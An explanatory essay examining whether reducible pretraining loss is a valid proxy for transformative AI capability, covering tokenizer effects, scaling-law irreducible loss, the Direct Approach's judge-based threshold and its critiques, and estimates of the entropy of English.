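# Whether reducible pretraining loss is a valid proxy for transformative capability

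## What pretraining loss measures and what the proxy claim says

Pretraining loss is the average size of a language model's error when it predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict what comes next at every point. The loss falls as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training text and computing power, and it follows curves regular enough that researchers can estimate the loss of a model nobody has built yet.

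Some forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, rely on that regularity. To get from the loss on these curves to a capability, forecasters usually subtract the part of the loss that no model could remove and treat a small enough remainder as human-level performance. This step rests on several separate assumptions, which are easier to distinguish once reducible loss is clearly defined.

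### From predictions to a number

Before a model sees any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its cost on the token that actually came next is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat instead, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short, is the average cost over all $n$ tokens:

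$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability for token $x_i$ given everything before it. Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", with one token per word and some invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability from the model | Cost in bits | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/256 | 8 | 5.55 |
| fell | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| all | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
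| night | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |

The model's total loss on the sentence is 16 bits, an average of 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, per token. Half of the total comes from the first word, which the model had to predict without context.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, here $e^{2.77} = 16$. *zip2zip* (2025) defines it equivalently as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The four probabilities multiply to 1/65,536, and the fourth root of that is 1/16, so the perplexity is again 16. Roughly, the model was as uncertain as if it faced 16 equally likely options at each step.

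Note that the average weights every token equally. An unexpected synonym and a wrong digit in a bridge calculation can cost exactly the same.

### Why a loss needs its tokenizer and its text

Suppose a different tokenizer cuts "night" into "ni" and "ght", and a model using it gives the whole sentence the same probability as before. The total loss is still 16 bits, but it is now spread over five tokens, so the loss drops to 3.2 bits per token and the perplexity drops from 16 to about 9, even though the prediction is no better. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this effect as a bias in per-token perplexity against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

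The usual remedy starts from an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019), that the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. So one divides the total by something that belongs to the text, such as its length in bytes. In the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses, with $L$ in nats per token:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

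Dividing by the number of characters instead of bytes gives bits per character. The two measures are nearly equal in English because the standard encoding stores almost every English character in one byte. "Rain fell all night" has 19 characters, including spaces, so its loss is 0.84 bits per character under either tokenizer. A more realistic conversion uses the average of about 4.73 bytes per token that *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports for English web text. At that rate, a loss of 2 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, or about 0.61 bits per byte.

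Bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this by scoring untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size, 200,000, give untrained scores that differ by 0.88 bits per byte. The test doesn't show how much of such a gap survives training. The problem matters for forecasts that apply a threshold from one family of models to another, but not for those that stay with one tokenizer.

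The text being predicted matters at least as much. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that scored about 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and about 1.03 on logs of a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others for any reader, so these scores don't show that Chinchilla was three times better at programming than at chatting. A loss describes a model, a tokenizer and a body of text jointly, and a figure such as 1.9 is hard to interpret unless the tokenizer and text are also given.

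### The part no model can remove

Suppose writers continue "Rain fell all" with "night" half the time and "day" the other half. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly still has an average loss of one bit, because the earlier text doesn't determine which word comes next. A model that gives "night" a probability of 3/4 and "day" 1/4 has an average loss of about 1.21 bits. One bit of that comes from the writers' unpredictability, and the other 0.21 comes from the model's error.

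This split holds in general. Write $p$ for the true distribution of the text. For any token, $-\log q = -\log p + \log(p/q)$, and averaging both sides over text drawn from $p$ gives

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The left side is the expected loss. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, which is the average loss of a perfect predictor. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of the true probability to the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The identity holds exactly, however the model works.

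For language, the entropy of the next token depends on how much earlier text is available, so *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the number of preceding tokens. This entropy decreases as the context grows and approaches a limit, the entropy rate. The paper also uses the fact that a model's loss is only an upper bound on this entropy. If a model has a loss of 2 nats, the entropy is at most 2 nats and may be lower. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the loss remaining at the floor reflects uncertainty about information that the input doesn't contain and that scaling can't supply.

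Nobody can observe $p$, only samples from it, so researchers approach the floor indirectly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Such a formula is called a scaling law. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training it for finitely many steps on a finite sample. Both terms shrink slowly toward zero as $N$ and $D$ grow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original plots. With the resulting exponents, halving the first term takes roughly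 seven times as many parameters, and halving the second takes roughly seven times as many tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which does not depend on $N$ or $D$. The reducible loss is $L - E$, the sum of the other two terms.

Reading $E$ as the entropy and the reducible loss as the KL divergence requires an assumption about transformers, the type of network used in these models. With unlimited data, an infinitely large transformer would have to match the data distribution exactly. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues stated this condition in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), where they proposed this reading for images, video and other data. Hoffmann and colleagues later said that $E$ should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption, because a fitted constant need not represent entropy. For example, *Scaling and evaluating sparse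 autoencoders* (2024) fitted scaling laws to networks that compress and reconstruct their input. A large enough network of this sort can reconstruct its input perfectly, so the researchers expected no irreducible term, yet the curves fitted substantially worse without one.

### The claim in five premises

The loss in a scaling law is the loss of a base model, a model that has only been pretrained. The assistants people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions or reward it for completing tasks.

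Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out the argument from loss to transformative AI for Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Their method has since become known as the Direct Approach. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Researchers know the floor of the loss, and it equals the entropy of the text.
2. A model whose loss is close enough to the floor produces text that is hard to tell from human text.
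3. A model that produces such text is about as competent as the people who wrote the original.
4. When the texts are long enough, the length of a scientific paper for instance, that competence includes the ability to do research.
5. An AI with the ability to do research would be transformative.

Reducible loss is mathematically connected to how hard it is to tell a model's text from human text. The KL divergence is the average evidence per token, for an ideal judge who knows both distributions, that a human text came from a human. If the reducible loss is the KL divergence, a small reducible loss means the judge has to read a lot to be confident. But the loss averages over human text, while a judge of the model's output reads model text. For example, a model might continue "Rain fell all" with "banana" one time in a hundred and otherwise match human writers perfectly. That flaw adds only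 about 0.015 bits to its loss at that position, but a judge who knows that no person writes "banana" there can identify the model as soon as the word appears.

No theorem covers the step from indistinguishable text to competence. Barnett and Besiroglu call "indistinguishability implies competence" a fundamental assumption of their approach and compare it to Turing's imitation game. They argue that if a model can write long, new code bases that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they compile, then it has learned to program in at least some functional sense. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, applies the same reasoning to research. If a reader can distinguish a model's papers from a talented scientist's only after reading several, he concludes that the model can do research as well as the scientist. The further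 claim that this research ability would transform the world is about economies, and nothing about text prediction bears on it.

The premises can fail in different ways. If researchers have misestimated the irreducible loss, the threshold sits at the wrong loss, and a better estimate could correct it. A better estimate wouldn't help if text can pass for a scientist's without the competence behind it, because then no threshold exists.

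### Weak proxy, necessary threshold, sufficient threshold

The weak reading of the proxy claim is only that lower loss goes with more capability. It doesn't require a value for $E$, since subtracting the same constant from every model's loss leaves their order unchanged, but it does require a fixed tokenizer and a fixed text. Schaeffer and Koyejo took 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and correlated their bits per byte on four benchmarks with their scores on those benchmarks. The correlations ran from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on school mathematics, whereas a dependable proxy would give strongly negative ones. Because the scores are noisy and models trained on the same documents don't differ much in quality, this is weak evidence against using loss to compare models across scales, but decent evidence against using it to compare models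 with different tokenizers.

Even when models with lower loss are more capable, the size of the difference in loss can be a poor guide to the difference in capability. Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned generative image models of increasing size to classify pictures. Classification kept improving along a power law at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly levelled off. They suggested that the "last few bits" of loss may carry significant meaning. If the same is true of text, a language model could become much more capable while its loss barely changes.

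The claim might instead be that a capability cannot appear until loss falls to some threshold. Go is a counterexample to the general form of this claim. As Barnett and Besiroglu point out, a model can be very competent at Go and still play quite unlike a human, and such a model would predict human moves poorly. Majumdar does derive limits that no model can pass at any scale, but these limits concern what information the input must contain. They don't set a level of pretraining loss that a machine researcher would have to reach.

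The forecasts rely on a sufficient threshold, a loss at which the capability is assured. Sempere describes it as a sufficient but not a necessary demonstration, and *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett's post on the method, presents the result as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that thinks reliably over long sequences. A model that gains the capability at a higher loss is consistent with this reading, which would be refuted only by a model that reached the threshold and lacked the capability. The sufficient reading also needs everything the weak one can do without, including a trustworthy value for $E$, which is 1.69 nats per token in the original fit and 1.82 in the refit. Even a tight correlation among existing models can't establish the sufficient reading, because none of those models has reached the threshold.

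## How forecasts turn a loss into a human-level threshold

A scaling law doesn't specify how low the loss must go before a model matches a person. Forecasters have estimated that threshold in three ways. Some extended the loss curve until it met an estimate of human perplexity or of the entropy of English. Others converted loss into benchmark scores and looked for where those scores reached human level. The Direct Approach bases the threshold on how much text a judge must read to tell the model from a human.

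### Extending the curve to human perplexity

A rough calculation from an online discussion in 2020, just after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, is about as simple as such a forecast can be. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0, or 1.92 when it first saw some solved examples. OpenAI had put human perplexity between 1 and 2 without giving a source. From this the calculation inferred that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, so a "GPT-human" would need half of GPT-3's loss. OpenAI's fitted curve for loss as a function of training compute was

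$$L(C) = 2.57\, C^{-0.048}$$

with $C$ in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for one day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73 nats. Because the exponent is so small, getting down to 0.86 takes about 2.2 million times as much compute.

The weak step is halving the loss, because a model with twice the perplexity doesn't have twice the loss. Perplexities of 3 and 1.5 correspond to losses of 1.10 and 0.41 nats, and if human perplexity on LAMBADA is 1, the human loss is zero and no ratio exists. The calculation also applies a ratio from one narrow test to web text in general. Most figures for human prediction come from experiments in which people guess or bet on the next character, a task they have little practice at. The curve also has no floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the floor for their own text at 1.69 nats. That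 number isn't directly comparable because their text and tokenizer were different, but if the floor for GPT-3's text is anywhere near it, no amount of compute would lower the loss to 0.86.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Barnett instead used the entropy of English as the target. He drew trend lines through published perplexities on several benchmarks and noted when the lines crossed "human-level" perplexity, for which he used entropy estimates between 0.4 and 0.8 bits per character. Barnett acknowledged at the time that a model at that level would predict text better than any person could.

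Barnett later decided he had skipped over a bigger problem. In a scaling law with an entropy floor, the loss reaches the floor only when parameters and data are both infinite, so if human-level performance means reaching the floor, it would take infinite compute. Fitting a straight line to past results obscures this, because the line eventually crosses any value, including values below the floor. Barnett therefore put human level slightly above the floor, and the Direct Approach is his attempt to work out how far above.

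### Going through benchmark scores

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used benchmark scores instead of human perplexity. The GPT-3 paper reported scores for eight models of different sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That is more data than is efficient for the small models, so plotting score against size would have understated the gains from a larger, well-trained model. Finnveden therefore plotted score against loss. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled each so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant the best possible score, which he took to be about 5% above human performance where a human figure existed. He then fitted straight lines and S-curves to the scores against the logarithm of the loss, and used OpenAI's scaling laws to find the compute required for each loss.

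In this design, the human-level threshold is a benchmark score, and loss only connects that score to compute. This requires models with the same loss to score about the same, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data while the other is large and trained on little. Finnveden called this his crucial assumption and was comfortable with it because lower loss seemed to predict better scores and he expected deviations on single benchmarks to average out. Most categories improved fairly steadily. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and a set of questions that people had written to fool language models. Scores on these barely moved until the end of the range, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have missed the rise.

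Finnveden estimated that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five to six orders would more likely than not be enough. He was much less sure what such scores would mean. Models often solve benchmarks through statistical regularities that the designers didn't notice. He also thought that no score on these tests would give much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas. He expected a model with near-optimal scores to automate tasks like customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most of the economy. This design therefore gives researchers a threshold they can check, but reaching it wouldn't mean that a model was transformative.

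Later work still forecasts benchmark scores but relies less on loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fits scores to scaling laws and tests the fits on held-out models. It finds that average scores across many tasks are moderately predictable from compute, and scores on individual tasks less so. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) hold the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fit a power law that predicts the logarithm of accuracy directly from the training budget. They report that this extrapolates better than predicting accuracy through loss. If that result holds up, a forecaster whose threshold is a benchmark score doesn't need the loss.

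### How long a judge must read

The Direct Approach needs the loss because it derives its threshold from what the loss measures. Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance, loosely, as the average number of samples (tokens, for text) a judge needs to reliably tell the model's behavior from a human expert's. In their chess example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, and almost all games end sooner, the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster.

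To calculate $k$, start with an ideal judge who knows both the human distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $q$. The judge reads one text, token by token, and begins with even odds on who wrote it. Each token shifts the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities. For example, two tokens in a row that are each three times likelier from the model bring the odds to 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence that the model wrote the text. In logarithms, the evidence for a human author after $k$ tokens is a sum:

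$$\ln \Lambda_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}{q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

The judge stops once the sum rises above $\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ or falls below the negative of that value, where $\gamma$ is the confidence the judge wants. The boundary is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ for 90% confidence and $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for 99%. This is a sequential probability ratio test, which dates to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

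The sum moves up and down like a random walk, but it has a drift. If a human wrote the text, the average step is the KL divergence, which equals the reducible loss if $E$ is the entropy. A result of Wald's then says that the average number of steps times the drift equals the average value of the sum when the judge stops, which is roughly the boundary. So the ideal judge needs about

$$k_{\text{ideal}} \approx \frac{\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L - E}$$

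tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu also allow for the times when the walk hits the wrong boundary first, which lowers $k$ by a fifth at 90% confidence. On the original constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would recognize it after about nine tokens.

No human reader is that good. To account for this, Barnett and Besiroglu divide every update to the judge's log-odds by a constant $s$, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge. This gives the formula that connects a length of text to a loss:

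$$k \approx \frac{s \,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{L - E} \qquad\text{or}\qquad L - E \approx \frac{s \,\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}{k}$$

They also give an equivalent description, in which the judge notices only a fixed fraction of the evidence but uses that part perfectly. A judge who notices a tenth of it is ten times slower on average.

The simplest version of this derivation treats tokens as independent draws, but words in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever one starts reading (stationary) and that a single text, if long enough, shows the statistics of the whole source (ergodic). Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, describes an ergodic speaker as someone with only one speech, so that any two long recordings are shifted copies of each other. Under these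 conditions, the average loss per token over one very long text provably converges to the expected loss, and the evidence still accumulates at the rate of the reducible loss.

Barnett and Besiroglu admit that real language violates this assumption, since a word can depend on words arbitrarily far back, but they keep it as a useful approximation. It could fail, for example, for a source that flips a coin and then writes either chemistry forever or law forever, which is stationary but not ergodic. A model might imitate the chemistry almost perfectly and the law badly, in which case the average loss wouldn't describe a judge's progress on either. The theorem also concerns the limit of infinite length, whereas the forecast is about texts of a few thousand tokens.

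Liu acknowledges another approximation. The loss is an average over human text, even when the judge is reading the model's text, so Liu assumes that evidence accumulates at about the same rate from both once the model is close enough to human.

### From a scientific paper to a loss

The formula still needs values for the slowdown and $k$. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch's staff for estimates and averaged them. The 15th and 85th percentiles were 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for $k$. If each estimate is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, as Barnett and Besiroglu assumed, the midpoints are about 53 for the slowdown and 21,000 tokens for $k$.

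Epoch AI bases the range for $k$ on the length of scientific papers, because it considers writing papers that are indistinguishable from real ones a strong candidate for a transformative task. In notes to an interactive version of the forecast, it puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens, so the midpoint for $k$ is the length of nearly four papers. Epoch AI calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges detect a model. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it, in which volunteers uncover a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure whether a human or a model wrote it.

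With the midpoints and 90% confidence, the required reducible loss is

$$L - E \approx \frac{53 \times 2.197}{21{,}000} \approx 0.0055 \text{ nats per token}$$

which is about 1/45 of Chinchilla's. To convert this into compute, take the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published: $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. If one splits a budget of $C$ FLOP between parameters and tokens in the way that minimizes the loss, the two reducible terms combine into

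$$L - E \approx \frac{1070}{C^{0.154}}$$

Setting this equal to 0.0055 gives $C \approx 3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, about 45 billion times Chinchilla's training compute. The model would have about $2 \times 10^{15}$ parameters and train on about $2 \times 10^{18}$ tokens, 1.5 million times as many as Chinchilla.

Since $k$ is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, it grows only as compute to the power 0.15. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and $k$ as linear, but that's only true on a plot with logarithmic axes. Doubling the length of text that can fool a judge takes about 90 times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 3 million times. The same exponent magnifies any mistake in the inputs. If the true slowdown is 5 rather than 53, the compute requirement goes up by a factor of several million. Here is what the formula gives for some other combinations:

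| Slowdown | Tokens the judge reads ($k$) | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 | 3,129 | 0.20 | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 53 | 5,600 (one paper) | 0.021 | $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 53 | 21,000 | 0.0055 | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
| 9.85 | 141,714 | 0.00015 | $4 \times 10^{44}$ |

The top and bottom rows combine extreme values of both inputs, but if the two estimates are independent, the middle 70% of the distribution still runs from about $10^{27}$ to $10^{42}$ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu criticized Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which based its compute estimates on comparisons with biology, because its distribution covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Theirs isn't obviously much narrower. They would reply that experiments could narrow it by several orders of magnitude. That is true for the uncertainty about the slowdown, but it's harder to see what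 experiment would let us find the right $k$ for transformative research.

It's also unclear whether anyone could recognize the threshold from a model's loss. The two published fits for $E$ differ by 0.13 nats, more than 20 times the 0.0055-nat margin the judge's test allows. The scaling law also describes loss on web text, while the text length used to set the threshold comes from scientific papers. Barnett accepts that web text may be a poor guide to how hard it is to learn scientific reasoning, and says the method needs scaling data from better text.

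Without measurements, Barnett suggests choosing the slowdown by intuition about the length over which Chinchilla can reason coherently. Someone who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post should pick a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. This estimates how long Chinchilla stays coherent rather than how quickly people detect its text. It therefore assumes that a model reasons well over exactly the lengths at which it can pass for human, which the method is supposed to establish.

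### Whether judges behave like this

Sempere calls the method "an elegant approach" and thinks most of its simplifications are reasonable, but the slowdown factor irritates him because judges who updated too slowly by a constant factor could notice, estimate the factor, and speed up.

This objection is strong because, at a slowdown of 53, a judge who reports 90% confidence holds evidence worth 53 times $\ln 9$, or about 116 nats. An ideal judge with the same evidence would put the odds at $e^{116}$ to 1. The slow judge would therefore practically never be wrong, and a few rounds of feedback would teach anyone in that position to answer sooner. The version in which judges notice only part of the evidence gives the same average number of tokens but avoids this problem, because such a judge who reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Sempere guesses that human judges also make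 errors, mistaking evidence for a person as evidence for the model, or the reverse.

He also doubts the derivation's assumption that judges finish close to the boundary. A model's output might be almost perfect except for occasional glaring mistakes, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. A single such mistake would take the judge from unsure to certain.

The effect on the formula can be large. Suppose a model, like the one with "banana", writes an absurd word once in a hundred tokens and is otherwise perfect. Its reducible loss is only 0.01 nats. With a slowdown of 53, the formula gives about 11,600 tokens, the length of two scientific papers, for a human judge to reach 90% confidence, but any reader would spot the model after about a hundred. At the other extreme, an ideal judge would eventually catch a model that uses commas slightly too often, while a human reader might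 never notice. The slowdown therefore depends on what kind of mistakes a model makes, and a value measured on one model may not apply to a better one. If training removes the glaring mistakes first, human judges will get slower relative to the ideal as models improve, and the threshold will be easier to reach than a constant slowdown suggests.

Sempere is also concerned that the scaling law has four adjustable constants besides $E$, and he recalls the old joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. He expects most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws continue to hold. He also wonders whether language can be ergodic if some texts contain new scientific discoveries, and which texts the average should cover, given that a model's training data contains no future papers. He leaves these questions open, but they matter because the method's example task is research,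 and an average over existing papers could be a poor guide to papers that depart from them.

Sempere describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI, conditional on scaling laws continuing and the simplifications not introducing too much error. He recommended publication mainly because the result could be a useful input to other forecasts.

### A bound that may be too high to matter

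The result is an upper bound partly because a system can be competent without resembling a human, as in Go. Someone may also find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. Barnett and Besiroglu call the bound soft. It holds only for given parameter values, which are guesses.

To get from the bound to a central estimate, Epoch AI shrinks the distribution toward $10^{25}$ FLOP by a factor of 5/7. If this applies to orders of magnitude, the $3 \times 10^{34}$ in the worked example becomes about $5 \times 10^{31}$. Epoch AI supports the adjustment only with its judgment that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as models of the current type remain dominant. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested testing the method on simpler tasks by calculating the compute needed for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then comparing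 the results with the compute that programs actually took. This would show how loose the bound tends to be, at least for games.

The bound can also be too low. The compute requirement in the first row of the table is lower than what the largest training runs had already used by early 2023. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution gave some probability to transformative AI having already arrived, so they updated it on the fact that it hadn't, which moved probability toward higher requirements. This is reasonable if the premises are right and only the inputs are in doubt. But the update corrects only for errors in the inputs, and a model that passed the threshold without being transformative would also be evidence against the premise that indistinguishable text implies competence.

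Liu takes seriously the opposite worry, that the bound is too high to be useful. He assumes a slowdown of 10 and a judge who decides at odds of 10 to 1. He puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which gives it a reducible loss of 0.14 nats. At that loss, it would go undetected for about 170 tokens, or 150 words. A typical scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long, and going undetected for that length would take about 2 billion times the compute. If GPT-4 cost \$10 million to train, a model that writes papers would cost $2 \times 10^{16}$ dollars, about 200 years of world economic output. (Epoch AI's figure of \$61 million for the largest training run of 2023 would make it over a thousand years.) The compute comes to about $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, close to the worked example above even though Liu's slowdown and length are both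 much smaller, because the answer depends only on their ratio.

Liu concludes that the first artificial general intelligence will almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, by which he means a model trained only to predict lightly filtered text. He thinks it would also need something else, perhaps better data, images and other media, or a better architecture.

Liu's arithmetic is fine, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. The threshold is only a sufficient condition, so a model might be able to do research at a much higher loss. To close this gap, Liu treats peer review as a Turing test and says that general intelligence has arrived when AI scientists pass it. But reviewers are supposed to check whether a paper's results are sound and new, and they don't reject it because its word frequencies are slightly off. Small differences like these could account for most of the last few hundredths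 of a nat. Liu's estimate is therefore for copying human papers almost perfectly, and doing research could require any amount less than that. Barnett lists this among the weaknesses of his own method, writing that the Direct Approach could be "fairly useless" if the bound is far above the real requirement.

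## What the irreducible loss of text is and how well it is known

The worked example of the Direct Approach requires a model whose loss is within 0.0055 nats per token of the floor. Liu ran the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on Wikipedia text and counted about 4.5 characters per token. At that rate the margin is 0.0018 bits per character, and anyone who wants to check whether a model is inside it has to know the entropy of the text about that precisely. Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English since 1951, and their results differ by far more than the margin:

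| Method | Bits per character | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| People guess the next letter (1951) | 0.6 to 1.3 | Upper bound, plus a lower bound that assumes ideal guessers |
| People bet on the next letter (1978) | 1.3 | Upper bound |
| Model that predicts each word from the two before it (1992) | 1.75 | Upper bound |
| Combination of several short-context models (2002) | 1.46 | Upper bound |
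| Compression with ever larger codebooks (2002) | 0.7 ± 0.2 | Extrapolation |
| Best compression of a Wikipedia file (January 2024) | 0.86 | Upper bound |
| Constant in the Chinchilla scaling law (2022) | 0.54 | Extrapolation |
| The same constant, refitted (2024) | 0.58 | Extrapolation |

The estimates disagree less than their spread suggests, since an upper bound of 1.75 is compatible with an entropy of 0.5. But apart from the bottom of the guessing range, every figure below 0.86 comes from extending a curve past the data. The last two also depend on Liu's 4.5 characters per token, which doesn't come from Chinchilla's own tokenizer and text. With the 4.73 bytes per token that applies to some English web text, 0.54 becomes 0.52, a change of about 15 times the margin.

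### Guessing and betting

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) first estimates the entropy of English from letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would take 4.70 bits to encode. Using the actual letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits, using the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.56, and using those of triples lowers it to about 3.3. Nobody had tables for longer sequences, so Shannon turned to people, who implicitly know a great deal about the statistics of their language.

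Claude Shannon had a subject read a passage up to some point and guess the next letter until he or she got it right. The passages were 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the subject could consult a dictionary and frequency tables. In a similar test with about 100 letters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

The number of guesses puts bounds on the entropy but doesn't determine it. Suppose a reader gets 80% of letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. The entropy could be 0.72 bits per letter, if every letter is a choice between two candidates with probabilities of 80% and 20%, or 0.4 bits, if 60% of the letters are certain and the rest are coin flips between two candidates. Shannon derived formulas for the upper and lower bounds, which give 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter with 100 letters of context. He summarized this as "of the order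 of one bit per letter". He added that structure across paragraphs and chapters might lower the figure, though estimates at those lengths become more erratic and depend more on the type of text.

The upper bound is valid because an identical twin of the subject, who would guess in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from the list of guess numbers, so the list contains all the information in the text. The lower bound is valid only if the subject always guesses the most likely letter first. Liu gives a counterexample in which a source alternates between two symbols, so its entropy is zero, but the subject always guesses the wrong symbol first. Shannon's formula then gives a lower bound of 2 bits. Real subjects make fewer mistakes than this, but their mistakes can still push the "lower bound" above the true entropy.

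*Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* tested where the actual entropy tends to fall between the two bounds. A compression program played the guessing game on a Thomas Hardy novel, and the program's probabilities gave the entropy relative to it. On the full novel, the bounds were 1.42 and 2.45 bits and the actual value was 2.06, about 63% of the way up. If the same fraction held for Shannon's subject, the entropy would be about 1.04 bits. However, the fraction was 91% when the program had only 10,000 characters to learn from, so it depends on how good the predictor is, and there is no particular reason to expect the same fraction for a person.

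Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. They pointed out that bounds from guessing don't in general converge on the entropy, however much text the subject reads. In their version, the subject divides all available capital among 27 symbols (the letters and the space) and wins back 27 times whatever was on the correct one. A subject who puts a fraction $b$ on the correct symbol multiplies the capital by $27b$. If $S_n$ is the capital after $n$ bets, starting from 1, then over a long text

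$$H \le \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

The right side is the average of $-\log_2 b$, which is the subject's cross-entropy loss. Betting therefore recovers the whole probability distribution, and someone who bets according to the true probabilities would reach the entropy. The subjects' result of 1.3 bits corresponds to capital growing about elevenfold with every letter. Because nobody bets perfectly, this result is an upper bound on the entropy.

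### Models and compression programs

Any other predictor can replace the human subject. The 1992 model in the table was trained on 583 million words of text, and its loss on about six million characters of other text was 1.75 bits per character. People with a hundred letters of context did better because the model could use only the two preceding words.

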